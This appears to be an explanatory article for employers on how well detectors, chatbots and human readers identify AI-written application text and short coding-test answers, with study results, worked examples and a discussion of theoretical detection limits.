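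Jabarian and Imas recommend that buyers first cap the false-positive rate at the highest level they can accept, then compare how much AI-written text each detector misses under that cap. At a cap of 0.01%, which allows no false positives on this collection, Pangram missed only about 1% of passages from most models. The other two detectors did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%.

False positives were rare in newer tests. Epoch AI ran the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words, all by well-known writers and from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period with little or no AI text.

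Detectors miss AI writing more often than they wrongly flag human writing. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter. Software that rewords AI text to avoid detection also defeats some products. A flag is therefore stronger evidence that a model wrote a letter than the lack of a flag is that a person did.

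The products also disagree more on ordinary documents than their test results suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed on 118 of them, labelling 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed, and nobody knows which product was right in those cases.

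A cheaper option is to ask a chatbot, which was unreliable until recently but now works about as well as a commercial detector. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave older and newer models the same simple prompt. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, where Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well overall and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so the conflict of interest would, if anything, favour Pangram over the chatbots. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-generated.

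### Why a good detector can fail on new material

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It trained RoBERTa detectors on four public text collections and tested each detector on all four. IntelLabs consists of peer reviews, FAID consists of student theses and paper abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE each mix several kinds of text. The table shows the percentage of AI text each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

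| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

The detectors do well on the collections they were trained on but often fail badly on the others. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss most of the AI text. The one trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.92 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the AI text there.

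These figures depend on adjusting the threshold to suit the new human texts. Without that adjustment, the detectors mainly harm honest writers. When Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, rotating through all ten, 60.4% of the human texts scored at least 0.95 for being machine-written. A recruiter would naturally take such a score as near-certainty.

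Both sets of results can be right because they concern different detectors. Shen and colleagues tested no commercial product, and each of their detectors was trained on a single collection. Pangram's developers train their detector on far more varied material and search for human writing that causes errors, which directly addresses the failure Shen and colleagues found. Jabarian and Imas also used common genres, such as news and product reviews, that a commercial detector has probably been trained on extensively.

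Detectors can also fail on text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each vendor's earlier versions and tested them on the next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of AI rewrites from 18 of the 20 new versions, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. The researchers also tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on the same material. It flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has since retired that version, but the results show that a detector can meet its vendor's claims about false positives and still miss most of the text from a particular model.

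Retraining on every version does not entirely solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged a text if any detector did. This caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

An employer can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on applications received before November 2022, which are the right genre and almost certainly written by humans. If the detector flags none of 300, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. To estimate how much AI text the detector misses, the employer can run it on several current models' answers to the employer's own questions, and repeat the test when important new models come out. Shen and colleagues found that local examples can also improve a detector. When they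 adapted a detector using ten human and ten AI texts from the new domain and combined it with the original, the average share of AI text caught rose from 59% to 69%.

### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

Most of these tests use text that is entirely human or entirely generated. But applicants often write a draft and ask a model to improve it, and detectors treat the result inconsistently. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. After a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags count as mistakes depends on the employer's rules on AI editing.

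Researchers and companies also define AI text differently. Desai and colleagues note that their benchmarks count any AI-edited text as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one benchmark changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount.

Pangram and GPTZero can return a "mixed" verdict as well as "human" or "AI", and employers would do better to disregard "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on real applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. The "AI" label was very rarely wrong, but counting "mixed" as AI raised Pangram's false-positive rate a lot. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. In Epoch AI's tests, neither product returned "mixed" for any of the 495 human passages, but those were by accomplished writers,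 and admissions essays are much closer to job applications.

A detector of prose also can't identify who supplied the content, which may matter more to an employer. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately whether a text's prose and its ideas (its claims, events and organisation) came from a human or an AI. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose as AI 81% of the time and the ideas as human 99% of the time. The reverse case is an applicant who asks a model what to say and then writes it in their own words. Pangram labelled nearly all such prose human, which is correct but not much help if the question was meant to test the applicant's thinking. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI in 98% of these texts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 50 such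 texts. These results also have little bearing on cover letters, where the content is mostly facts about the applicant.

### Short answers

Application forms often ask for answers of 100 words or less, and short texts give a detector less evidence. In the four-word example above, the curvature was 1. A 400-word text with the same mix of likely and less likely words would have a log-likelihood of −500, with a μ of −600 and a σ of 10, for a curvature of 10. The gap between the log-likelihood and μ grows in proportion to length, while σ grows only with the square root of length. In a four-word text, a few different word choices can reverse the result. If the writer had used a less likely word every time, the curvature would have been −2 and the Binoculars score 1.14, both of which point to a human writer.

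Bao and colleagues found that their method's accuracy rose steadily as passages got longer. The errors on Amazon reviews in the table from Jabarian and Imas show the same effect in commercial detectors. The worst figures for very short text come from news passages of under 50 words by Claude Opus 4, of which GPTZero missed 44% and Pangram 22%. But those percentages are consistent with four and two misses out of nine passages, so they don't mean much. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages of this length, which is arguably the most sensible response.

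Forms with several short answers also raise an applicant's risk of a false positive, because the detector can make a mistake on each answer. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written answers and its mistakes are independent, 4.9% of honest applicants who submit five answers will have at least one flagged. The admissions study likewise found higher false-positive rates per applicant than per essay.

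### Human readers

In one experiment, recruiters did no better than chance at recognising AI writing, although many recruiters believe they can do it. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in general did only slightly better than chance.

Some readers detect AI text much better than the recruiters did. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people read 300 non-fiction articles, labelled each one human or AI, and explained their decisions. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing, but had no special training, was wrong about only one article. They relied heavily on words that models overuse, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was. Their familiarity with AI text probably explains much of why they did better than the recruiters. They also had full articles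 and five votes, while a recruiter usually reads a letter quickly and alone.

Later work partly confirms the cues these readers used. When Desai and colleagues had models explain their verdicts, the explanations listed hedged statements as a sign of AI prose, explicitly stated themes or morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Desai and colleagues point out that these cues match earlier findings. However, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer also co-wrote the newer paper, and the models may have learned the cues from published research on AI writing.

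The evidence about vocabulary is more independent. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the more two model versions' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one performed on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). This supports the readers' attention to particular words, but it also means that lists of such words go out of date. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions. A recruiter who learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing in 2023 and has hardly used it since may also fail to recognise text from newer versions.

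Writing style also differs between companies' models. In descriptions that Desai and colleagues gathered from several models, GPT's text hedges and favours aphorisms, Claude's has dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini's uses many adjectives and gives invented people the same few common names. Russell and colleagues had noticed earlier that OpenAI's o1-pro tended to use the names of real people, so invented names are a useful cue for only some models.

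Recruiters who trust their own judgement can test it on a shuffled mix of 20 old cover letters and 20 new ones written by current models. Someone guessing would get 27 or more of the 40 right about one time in 50. A recruiter who got 36 right could still have wrongly called two of the old letters AI, a false-positive rate of 10%.

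## Detecting model-written code

The prose detectors described above look for habits in a writer's choice of words. A programmer has fewer choices, so a program usually contains less evidence of who wrote it than a cover letter of the same length. Detection is hardest in coding tests, where programs are short and every candidate is given the same task.

### Why code is harder than prose

One coding-test problem mentioned earlier asks for the first character in a string that does not repeat. A good answer in Python could be:

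```python
from collections import Counter

def first_unique(s):
    counts = Counter(s)
    for c in s:
        if counts[c] == 1:
            return c
```

Once the writer has decided to count the characters in a string and then go through it again, Python's syntax determines most of the rest. For example, a colon has to follow `for c in s`. The writer mainly chooses the names, whether to use `Counter` or count by hand, and whether to add a comment. A strong candidate and a model could easily submit identical programs, and then no detector could tell from the code who wrote which.

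Likelihood statistics developed for prose are weaker on code because syntax forces some of the tokens. A forced token has a probability close to 1, so its log probability is close to 0 and it adds length but almost no evidence. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that the rules of a programming language can hide the differences in style that prose detectors use. Standard problems narrow the choices further. Chauhan and Nur suggest that different models' solutions to contest problems look alike partly because such problems have few valid approaches, and people face the same limit.

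Formatters then remove much of the remaining style. These programs, such as Black for Python, standardize spacing, line breaks and quotation marks, often every time the programmer saves the file. Code written by people with opposite habits, or by a model, ends up with the same layout after going through the same formatter.

### Matching against stored solutions

The simplest method is to give the test question to several models many times, store their programs, and compare each submission with them. Software that looks for copying between candidates works in much the same way. It typically removes comments and spacing, replaces every name with a placeholder, and counts how many short runs of tokens two programs share. For example, `for c in s:` and `for char in text:` both become `for ID in ID:`, so the two lines share every run of three tokens.

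Replacing names with placeholders helps to find copies, but it removes some of the few clues to who wrote a short program. Two honest candidates who count the characters and then scan the string will match each other and the model's solution. A match across several hundred tokens of a take-home project is much stronger evidence of copying. In either case, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the candidate wrote the code, because a model can write a different solution each time.

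To find out how often matches happen by chance, an employer can compare the stored solutions with correct answers that candidates submitted before November 2022. If a third of those answers match, a match today is only weak evidence that a candidate used AI.

### Layout, comments and syntax trees

Other detectors measure properties that do not depend on the problem being solved. Some of these properties concern layout, such as indentation and the share of lines that are comments. Others come from the program's syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program are nested (for instance, a condition inside a loop inside a function). The detector can use the tree to count loops or levels of nesting.

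Yotkova and colleagues began with about 30 such features and found that only two helped consistently: the share of lines that are comments and the share of comment words that are verbs. Their detector was a decision tree only two levels deep with a few handwritten rules, but it finished in the top 15% of entries in the SemEval-2026 code-detection competition.

Some of that success came from flaws in the data. About 5,000 of the 500,000 training examples had the name of the programming language on its own line above the code, apparently left over from how chatbots format answers. The researchers first submitted "human" as the answer for everything, then added a rule that flagged code with such a line. The rule raised their macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human code and AI code, by 0.05. In a hiring test, a stray word like that would usually stop the program from running, so it would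 rarely appear in an answer that passes.

Six detectors that used syntax-tree features, with or without word counts, did badly at separating human code from AI code in *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of two million code samples. All six had a macro F1 of 0.180. About 22% of the test code came from models, so labelling every sample as AI would give the same score. The best detector that used only word counts scored 0.431, below the 0.457 expected from random labels. It had learned to associate names such as `answer`, `result` and `index` with models, and `li`, `nums` and `cur` with people.

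### Rewriting the code

DetectGPT's idea of comparing a text with reworded versions also has counterparts for code. One is to have a model rewrite the program and then measure how much changed, on the theory that a model will change less in code that already resembles its own output. But a model might leave `first_unique` unchanged whether a person or a model wrote it, because there is so little to improve.

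DetectCodeGPT makes smaller changes, inserting spaces and line breaks and measuring how they affect the program's probability. It does this because models space their code more regularly than people do, but a formatter gives human code the same regularity. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which DetectCodeGPT caught 0.4% of AI-involved files at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with the 1% that flagging files at random would have caught.

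### Trained classifiers and general models

Trained detectors for code work like those for prose, except that developers usually start from a language model already trained on code, such as CodeBERT or UniXcoder. They then train it further on programs labelled human or AI. Most of these detectors give one score for the whole program, which suits a file written entirely by a model. If a model wrote only ten lines out of a hundred, the other ninety can make those ten hard to detect.

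An employer can also ask a general model who wrote the code. *AICD Bench* tested this on a 5% sample of its data. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro F1 of 0.572 with a one-line question and 0.623 with a checklist of signs, such as uniform comments or commented-out experiments. Both scores were higher than those of every detector trained for the same task in the benchmark. But the checklist lowered the score of another model, Gemma 3, from 0.585 to 0.549, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another. These were 2025 models, and the strongest current ones, which did so well with prose, may do better with code too.

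### A likelihood ratio for every token

Xu and colleagues try to keep the evidence from a few lines from disappearing into an average. They start with a code model of 1.5 billion parameters and make two versions of it by training small sets of extra weights, one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. Both versions then give a probability to every token in the candidate's program. The score for token t is

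sₜ = log p_AI(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − log p_human(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

Here xₜ is the token and x₍<t₎ is everything before it. A positive score means that the token is more typical of AI code, and a negative score that it is more typical of human code. The file's score is the average over all its tokens. Suppose a candidate has written `for char in s:` and the two versions give these probabilities (invented for the example, with natural logarithms):

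| Token | AI version | Human version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| `char` | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| `s` | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| `:` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.14 |

The tokens `in` and `:`, which the syntax practically forces, don't affect the ratio. Neither does `for`, which is less predictable but equally likely under both versions. This is the main advantage over the statistics for prose, which treat predictability itself as a sign that a model wrote the text. When Xu and colleagues used only the AI version's likelihood, without subtracting the human version's, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, compared with 0.84 for the ratio.

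The example also shows that one name can greatly change the result. If the candidate had written `c`, and the two probabilities for that token were swapped, the line's average would be −0.42. Averages in real files are much closer to zero. Xu and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0116 for a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, the AI version gives each token a probability only about 1.2% higher, on average, than the human version does. The method therefore needs many tokens to give a meaningful result.

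A second version of the method divides the file into blocks of 8 or 16 lines. A small neural network uses statistics from each block and its neighbours to estimate whether the block contains AI code, and the file's score is the average of those estimates.

### How much the new method catches

For their main test, Xu and colleagues took human-written files from public repositories and used AI to produce counterparts in six ways. In the first two, one model summarised the file as a specification and another wrote a new program from that specification, without access to the original. The first used four writer models that had also supplied the training data, and the second used four new ones. In the third, a model was given the original and wrote its own version. In the other three, which left human code in the file, a model completed the file from its opening lines, refactored it (improved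 its structure in place, often through many changes of a line or two), or filled in passages that the researchers had removed.

The table gives the percentage of model-written files detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first column shows the result from the best of six zero-shot detectors for each row, and DroidDetect is the trained detector with the highest average.

| What the model did | Best zero-shot | DroidDetect | Token ratio | With 8-line blocks |
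|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, familiar models | 1.0 | 67.6 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| Whole file, new models | 0.8 | 64.0 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Whole file, original seen | 0.8 | 57.2 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| Completion | 3.3 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Refactoring | 0.5 | 20.2 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| Filled-in passages | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11.2 |

On average, no zero-shot detector caught more than 0.9% of files containing model-written code. DroidDetect caught 36%, the token ratio 47%, and the version with 8-line blocks 48%. The 48% is an average of about 74% for files written entirely by a model and about 23% for partly human ones, so it describes neither case well. If a candidate had a model fill gaps in their own program, the best version would miss it nearly nine times out of ten. Across the three mixed cases, the version with 8-line blocks caught 11% of files in which the model had written under a fifth of the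 lines, and 48% of those in which it had written at least four-fifths.

The zero-shot detectors failed because they rely on AI code being more predictable than human code, which was not true of this material. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both had an AUROC below 0.5 on whole files, so the AI code was, if anything, less predictable. On another collection, HybridCodeAuthorship, a zero-shot method based on word ranks had an AUROC of 0.007, scoring the purely human file as more machine-like in over 99% of pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute this to boilerplate, the standard passages that people copy between projects.

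DroidDetect differs from the new method in both base model and design, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of the token ratio. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the same base model and files as the new method. It caught 30.5% on average, while the token ratio caught 47.1%, which is good evidence that the ratio itself helps.

Much of the evidence comes from comments. The token ratio caught 23% of files when computed from comments alone and 6% when computed from code alone. Layout seems less important. A classifier that measured only spacing and blank lines had an average AUROC of 0.60, and erasing all formatting lowered the ratio's AUROC from 0.838 to 0.802. But erasing formatting could still cause a large loss at a 1% false-positive rate, because Xu and colleagues report only AUROC for that test. Removing comments lowered AUROC by the same small amount,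 yet it cut the share of files caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 47% to 21%.

### The false-positive check

An employer needs to know whether a threshold set on one collection of code keeps its false-positive rate on other human code. Xu and colleagues tested this on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, without changing the thresholds. The token ratio flagged 0.60% of the files and the version with 8-line blocks flagged 0.72%, both below the intended 1%. This is convincing evidence that the thresholds hold for ordinary repository code.

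The rate varied by language. The token ratio flagged 0.33% of Python files and 0.28% of Java files, but 1.42% of PHP files. The version with 16-line blocks flagged 4.3% of files in Dart, a language used mainly for mobile apps, although that was only about 11 of 255 files. An employer that accepts answers in any language would need to check the rate for each language, or candidates who chose an unusual one could face a higher risk of a false accusation.

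Highlighting suspicious passages is much riskier than scoring the whole file. At the thresholds for smaller units, the method wrongly flagged 9.9% of 8-line blocks and 17% of single lines. A 30-line answer contains four such blocks, so if errors were independent, about a third of honest candidates would have at least one highlighted. The true share would be lower because errors probably cluster in the same files. Even so, a recruiter could easily mistake a highlighted passage for proof.

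Catch rates vary with the data much more than the false-positive rate does. Xu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound because they used few models and prompts. When they tried the method on two outside collections without retraining, its best version caught 15.9% of AI code from AICD Bench and 14.5% from DroidCollection, again with 1% of human code flagged. After they trained it on examples from DroidCollection, it caught 94% there. A vendor could therefore accurately report a 94% catch rate for a detector that catches only 15% of the AI code in a customer's data.

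### New languages and new kinds of program

*AICD Bench* divides this distribution shift into four levels. It trains detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Java and Python, then tests them on code that differs in language, purpose (research code or general software), or both.

| Purpose of the code | Languages | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | As in training | 0.63 |
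| Algorithmic problems | New | 0.42 |
| Research and general software | As in training | 0.20 |
| Research and general software | New | 0.21 |

These averages include the six detectors that scored the same as labelling everything AI would, so the better detectors scored above 0.63 on familiar code. Even so, code with a new purpose lowered scores far more than code in a new language, perhaps because research code is full of explanatory comments and contest solutions have hardly any. A detector trained on contest solutions may therefore work tolerably on an algorithm question but fail on a take-home project in the same language.

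In a separate task, detectors had to classify code as human, AI, hybrid (human code that a model rewrote or completed), or adversarial (from models prompted or tuned to imitate people). The best detector, ModernBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.617. Each row below shows how ModernBERT labelled one kind of code, in rounded percentages.

| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled hybrid | Labelled adversarial |
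|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| AI | 3 | 78 | 13 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 58 | 39 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 7 | 19 | 2 | 72 |

The detector labelled most hybrid code as fully AI, so it could not reliably separate a candidate who had a model tidy their program from one who had a model write all of it. An employer that wants to detect any AI involvement could merge the last three columns. The detector would then flag 98% of hybrid code and 93% of adversarial code, but also 23% of human code, far too many for hiring.

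The SemEval-2026 competition posed a similar challenge. ACL's call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, lists hiring evaluations as one reason for the challenge. In the main task, the training data was again algorithmic code in three languages, and the test added code in other languages and for other purposes.

| Entry | Macro F1 on the test | Place among 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | 0.789 | not given |
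| Ispas and Nisioi | 0.737 | 6th |
| *mcdok* | 0.698 | 10th |
| Random labels | 0.500 | |
| Organisers' CodeBERT baseline | 0.305 | |

In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) trained a general language model to answer with a single token for "human" or "machine", and stopped after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. In *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Ispas and Nisioi (2026) repeatedly held one programming language out of training to test their detector on unfamiliar languages. Both detectors scored well above the baseline on macro F1, but that score does not show how many human programs they mislabelled as machine-written.

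Two detectors scored well on familiar data but poorly on new data. Yotkova and colleagues tried a detector based on GraphCodeBERT that had a macro F1 of 0.98 on validation data and 0.25 on a sample of the test. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reported an F1 of 0.99 in training and 0.35 on new languages and purposes. On the new languages and purposes, the detector caught 88% of AI code, but only 22% of the code it flagged was AI-generated. If the test had the same share of AI code as *AICD Bench*, programs flagged at random would have been AI-generated just as often.

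Chauhan and Nur report the highest score, 0.845, but their paper doesn't say where they placed in the ranking. Their results for each class also imply an accuracy of about 85%, not the 89% they state. Even if the score is right, their detector flagged 24% of human code. They conclude that a person must review any decision with serious consequences.

Raising the threshold for flagging code improved the results of the detector in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. It scored 0.48 when it flagged anything it rated more likely AI than human, and 0.698 when it flagged only code it rated as certainly AI. A rating of 90% or even 99% from such a detector is not the probability that a model wrote the code. The competition also had a task with the same four kinds of code as *AICD Bench*, in which *mcdok* came fifth of 32 with 0.686. In a later analysis on similar data, hybrid code was again the hardest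 kind to identify, and the detector mostly confused it with fully AI code.

### Do code detectors go out of date?

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) argues that code detectors have a limited useful life because the models they must recognise keep changing. The test used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one solution from each of seven generators, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and StarCoder. Two dedicated code detectors, GPTSniffer and one that Djire calls DetectCodeGPT, labelled nearly all the code as AI-generated. They were right half the time only because half the code in each test was AI-generated. GPTZero, better known for detecting AI-generated prose, did little better. Judging by its scores, it flagged about 15 of the 18 human programs as AI-generated.

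The detectors' age is a poor explanation for this serious failure. Their mistakes were on the human programs, which do not change when a company releases a new model, and the generators were also old. According to Chauhan and Nur, GPTSniffer originally did well on ChatGPT's code, yet here it could not separate ChatGPT's solutions from human ones. More likely, these programs differed from the ones its developers had used. There is also some doubt about what Djire tested, because the paper cited for DetectCodeGPT is about a different detector.

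Researchers could test whether a detector becomes less accurate as models change by running it on code that successive versions of a model wrote for the same problems. Nakajima and Mizuno did a similar test with scientific abstracts. The nearest evidence for code is a comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which models new to the detector were no harder to detect than familiar ones. But those models all came from about the same period, so the result provides little evidence of how well detectors will work on later models.

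Djire also asked eight general models to judge the code. With a simple question, GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on the generator, much better than the dedicated detectors. When Djire told it to consider names, comments and the program's purpose first, its F1 for human code fell from at least 0.75 to 0.40 or less. Claude Sonnet 5 improved with a similar prompt about names and comments, and its accuracy on ChatGPT's solutions rose from 71% to 94%.

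The oddest result was Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy of only 8% when the AI solutions came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. It labelled about 17 of the 18 human programs AI and 16 of the 18 AI programs human. Errors this consistent mean that the model detected a real difference between the two groups but reversed the labels. An employer should therefore test any model on programs of known origin, including far more than 18 written by humans, before relying on its labels.

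### A 30-line test answer

None of these studies reports error rates for answers of about 30 lines that candidates wrote for an employer's coding test. *AICD Bench* comes closest, with a median sample of nearly 40 lines and training data that consists of algorithmic problems. But it does not give results by length, and contest programmers may not write like job applicants under time pressure.

Some evidence suggests that detection could work on coding tests, which mostly use algorithmic problems in popular languages, where trained detectors do best. Thirty lines of code, or about 300 tokens at ten tokens a line, may also be long enough in principle. When Chauhan and Nur limited their detector to 256 tokens of each program, its accuracy on familiar data was still 99.0%, compared with 99.3% at 512 tokens. At 64 tokens, accuracy fell to 94.7%. However, the shortened samples were often pieces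 of longer programs, and the same detector did much worse on unfamiliar code.

However, detectors can mistake an honest answer for AI-generated code when it is short, as a good programmer's answer to an easy problem often is. *AICD Bench* found human programs that every detector labelled AI, but no AI programs that every detector labelled human. One of the human programs was a contest solution of about seven lines that reads two inputs and prints "yes" or "no", which the paper says contains too little signal. Chauhan and Nur's detector also flagged a human function that consisted of a single concise line.

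The human files in the main test by Xu and colleagues averaged 81 lines, so a 30-line answer offers less than half as much evidence. It may also have no comments, and their method caught far fewer files without them. With the same threshold, a 300-token answer would be flagged if its token scores totaled about 3.5, which three choices like `char` in the earlier example would reach if nothing offset them. The 0.6% false-positive rate on repository files may therefore not hold for short answers.

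Starter code can also cause detection errors. *AICD Bench* found that its detectors gave too much weight to standard text such as `class Solution`, and that the name `TreeNode` often made them more likely to label human code as AI-written. Coding platforms often supply such text, so before running a detector, an employer should remove anything that every candidate was given.

If a question is old enough to have archived answers from before AI coding tools, the employer can check a detector as it would for prose, by running it on those answers and on current models' solutions. It should compare only answers that pass all the hidden test cases. Otherwise, a detector that had only learned to recognise correct code could appear to recognise AI code, and it would flag the strongest honest candidates. A question written this year has no such archive, so the employer would need to have people answer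 it under supervision to find out how often the detector flags honest candidates.

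## Watermarks and the limits on any detector

Better training data can improve a detector's accuracy, but only up to a limit. The more often people and models produce the same work, as they do with short programs, the lower that limit is for any possible detector. A model's provider can raise the limit by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the model's text recognisable later.

### Total variation distance

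Suppose models end 60% of their answers to an application question with a summary sentence, people end 40% of theirs that way, and the answers don't differ in any other way. A detector that flags every answer with a summary catches 60% of the models' answers and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones. The difference between these rates is 20 percentage points, and no other rule can produce a larger one.

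This largest possible difference is the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and model output. If H stands for human writing, M for the model's, and E for any set of texts, then

TV(M, H) = max_E |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

TV is 0 if people produce each text as often as models do, and 1 if they never produce any of the same texts. In the example, it is 0.2.

At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. If E is that set, the true-positive rate is P_M(E) and the false-positive rate is P_H(E). The two can't differ by more than TV, so

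true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A limit on AUROC follows. If someone plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, in a square with sides of 1, AUROC is the area under the curve. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees to the top. The line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives the bound in Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

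AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most model work caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a TV of 0.9, a detector could have a nearly perfect AUROC but would still miss at least 9% of model work at a 1% false-positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an employer who wants to catch 90% of model work at that rate needs a TV of at least 0.89.

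Real detectors may fall far short of these ceilings. In the summary-sentence example, an employer who accepts 1% false positives could flag only one in 40 of the answers with a summary, chosen at random, and would catch 1.5% of the models' answers. To catch 21%, the detector would need something like a feature that appears in a fifth of the models' answers and never in people's.

### Why nobody knows the ceiling

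As Sadasivan and colleagues stress, the bound on detector performance holds for any group of people and any model, and each pairing has its own total variation distance (TV). Many adults make spelling mistakes that models avoid, which helps to distinguish their writing from a model's, but most applicants for an editing job don't make such mistakes. TV also depends on the prompt. A letter that a model writes from a job advert probably differs more from human letters than one it writes from the applicant's own draft.

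Measuring TV directly would require knowing the probability of every possible text, and there are far too many. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups in web pages with those in the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The estimated TV fell as they moved from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest. They took this as support for their view that detection will get harder as models improve.

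That is weak evidence about current models. Merging thousands of tokens into five groups hides most differences between texts, so the true TV could be much higher and may not have fallen. GPT-2 also mostly imitated web text, while companies train today's chatbots to answer in a particular style.

Detector tests provide a better clue, because the inequality also means that TV is at least the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram caught over 97% of AI passages and flagged no human ones, so TV on that material was probably about 0.97 or more. A poor result is much less informative, because the detector may have missed differences that were there.

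### More text, or more samples

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a low TV for one text does not make detection impossible, because an investigator can often collect more texts, and small differences add up across them. For instance, the employer in the example could take several independent answers, either all by people or all by a model, and count how many end with a summary.

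| Number of answers | TV | Most model work caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 96% |

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, as long as it is above 0 for a single sample. The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², using the single-sample TV, so halving the difference between human and AI text quadruples the number of samples needed.

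Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same kind of source. That jump is suspiciously large, because a second independent text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if scores follow bell curves. The team made the pairs by recombining a fixed set of texts, so some texts may have appeared in both training and testing.

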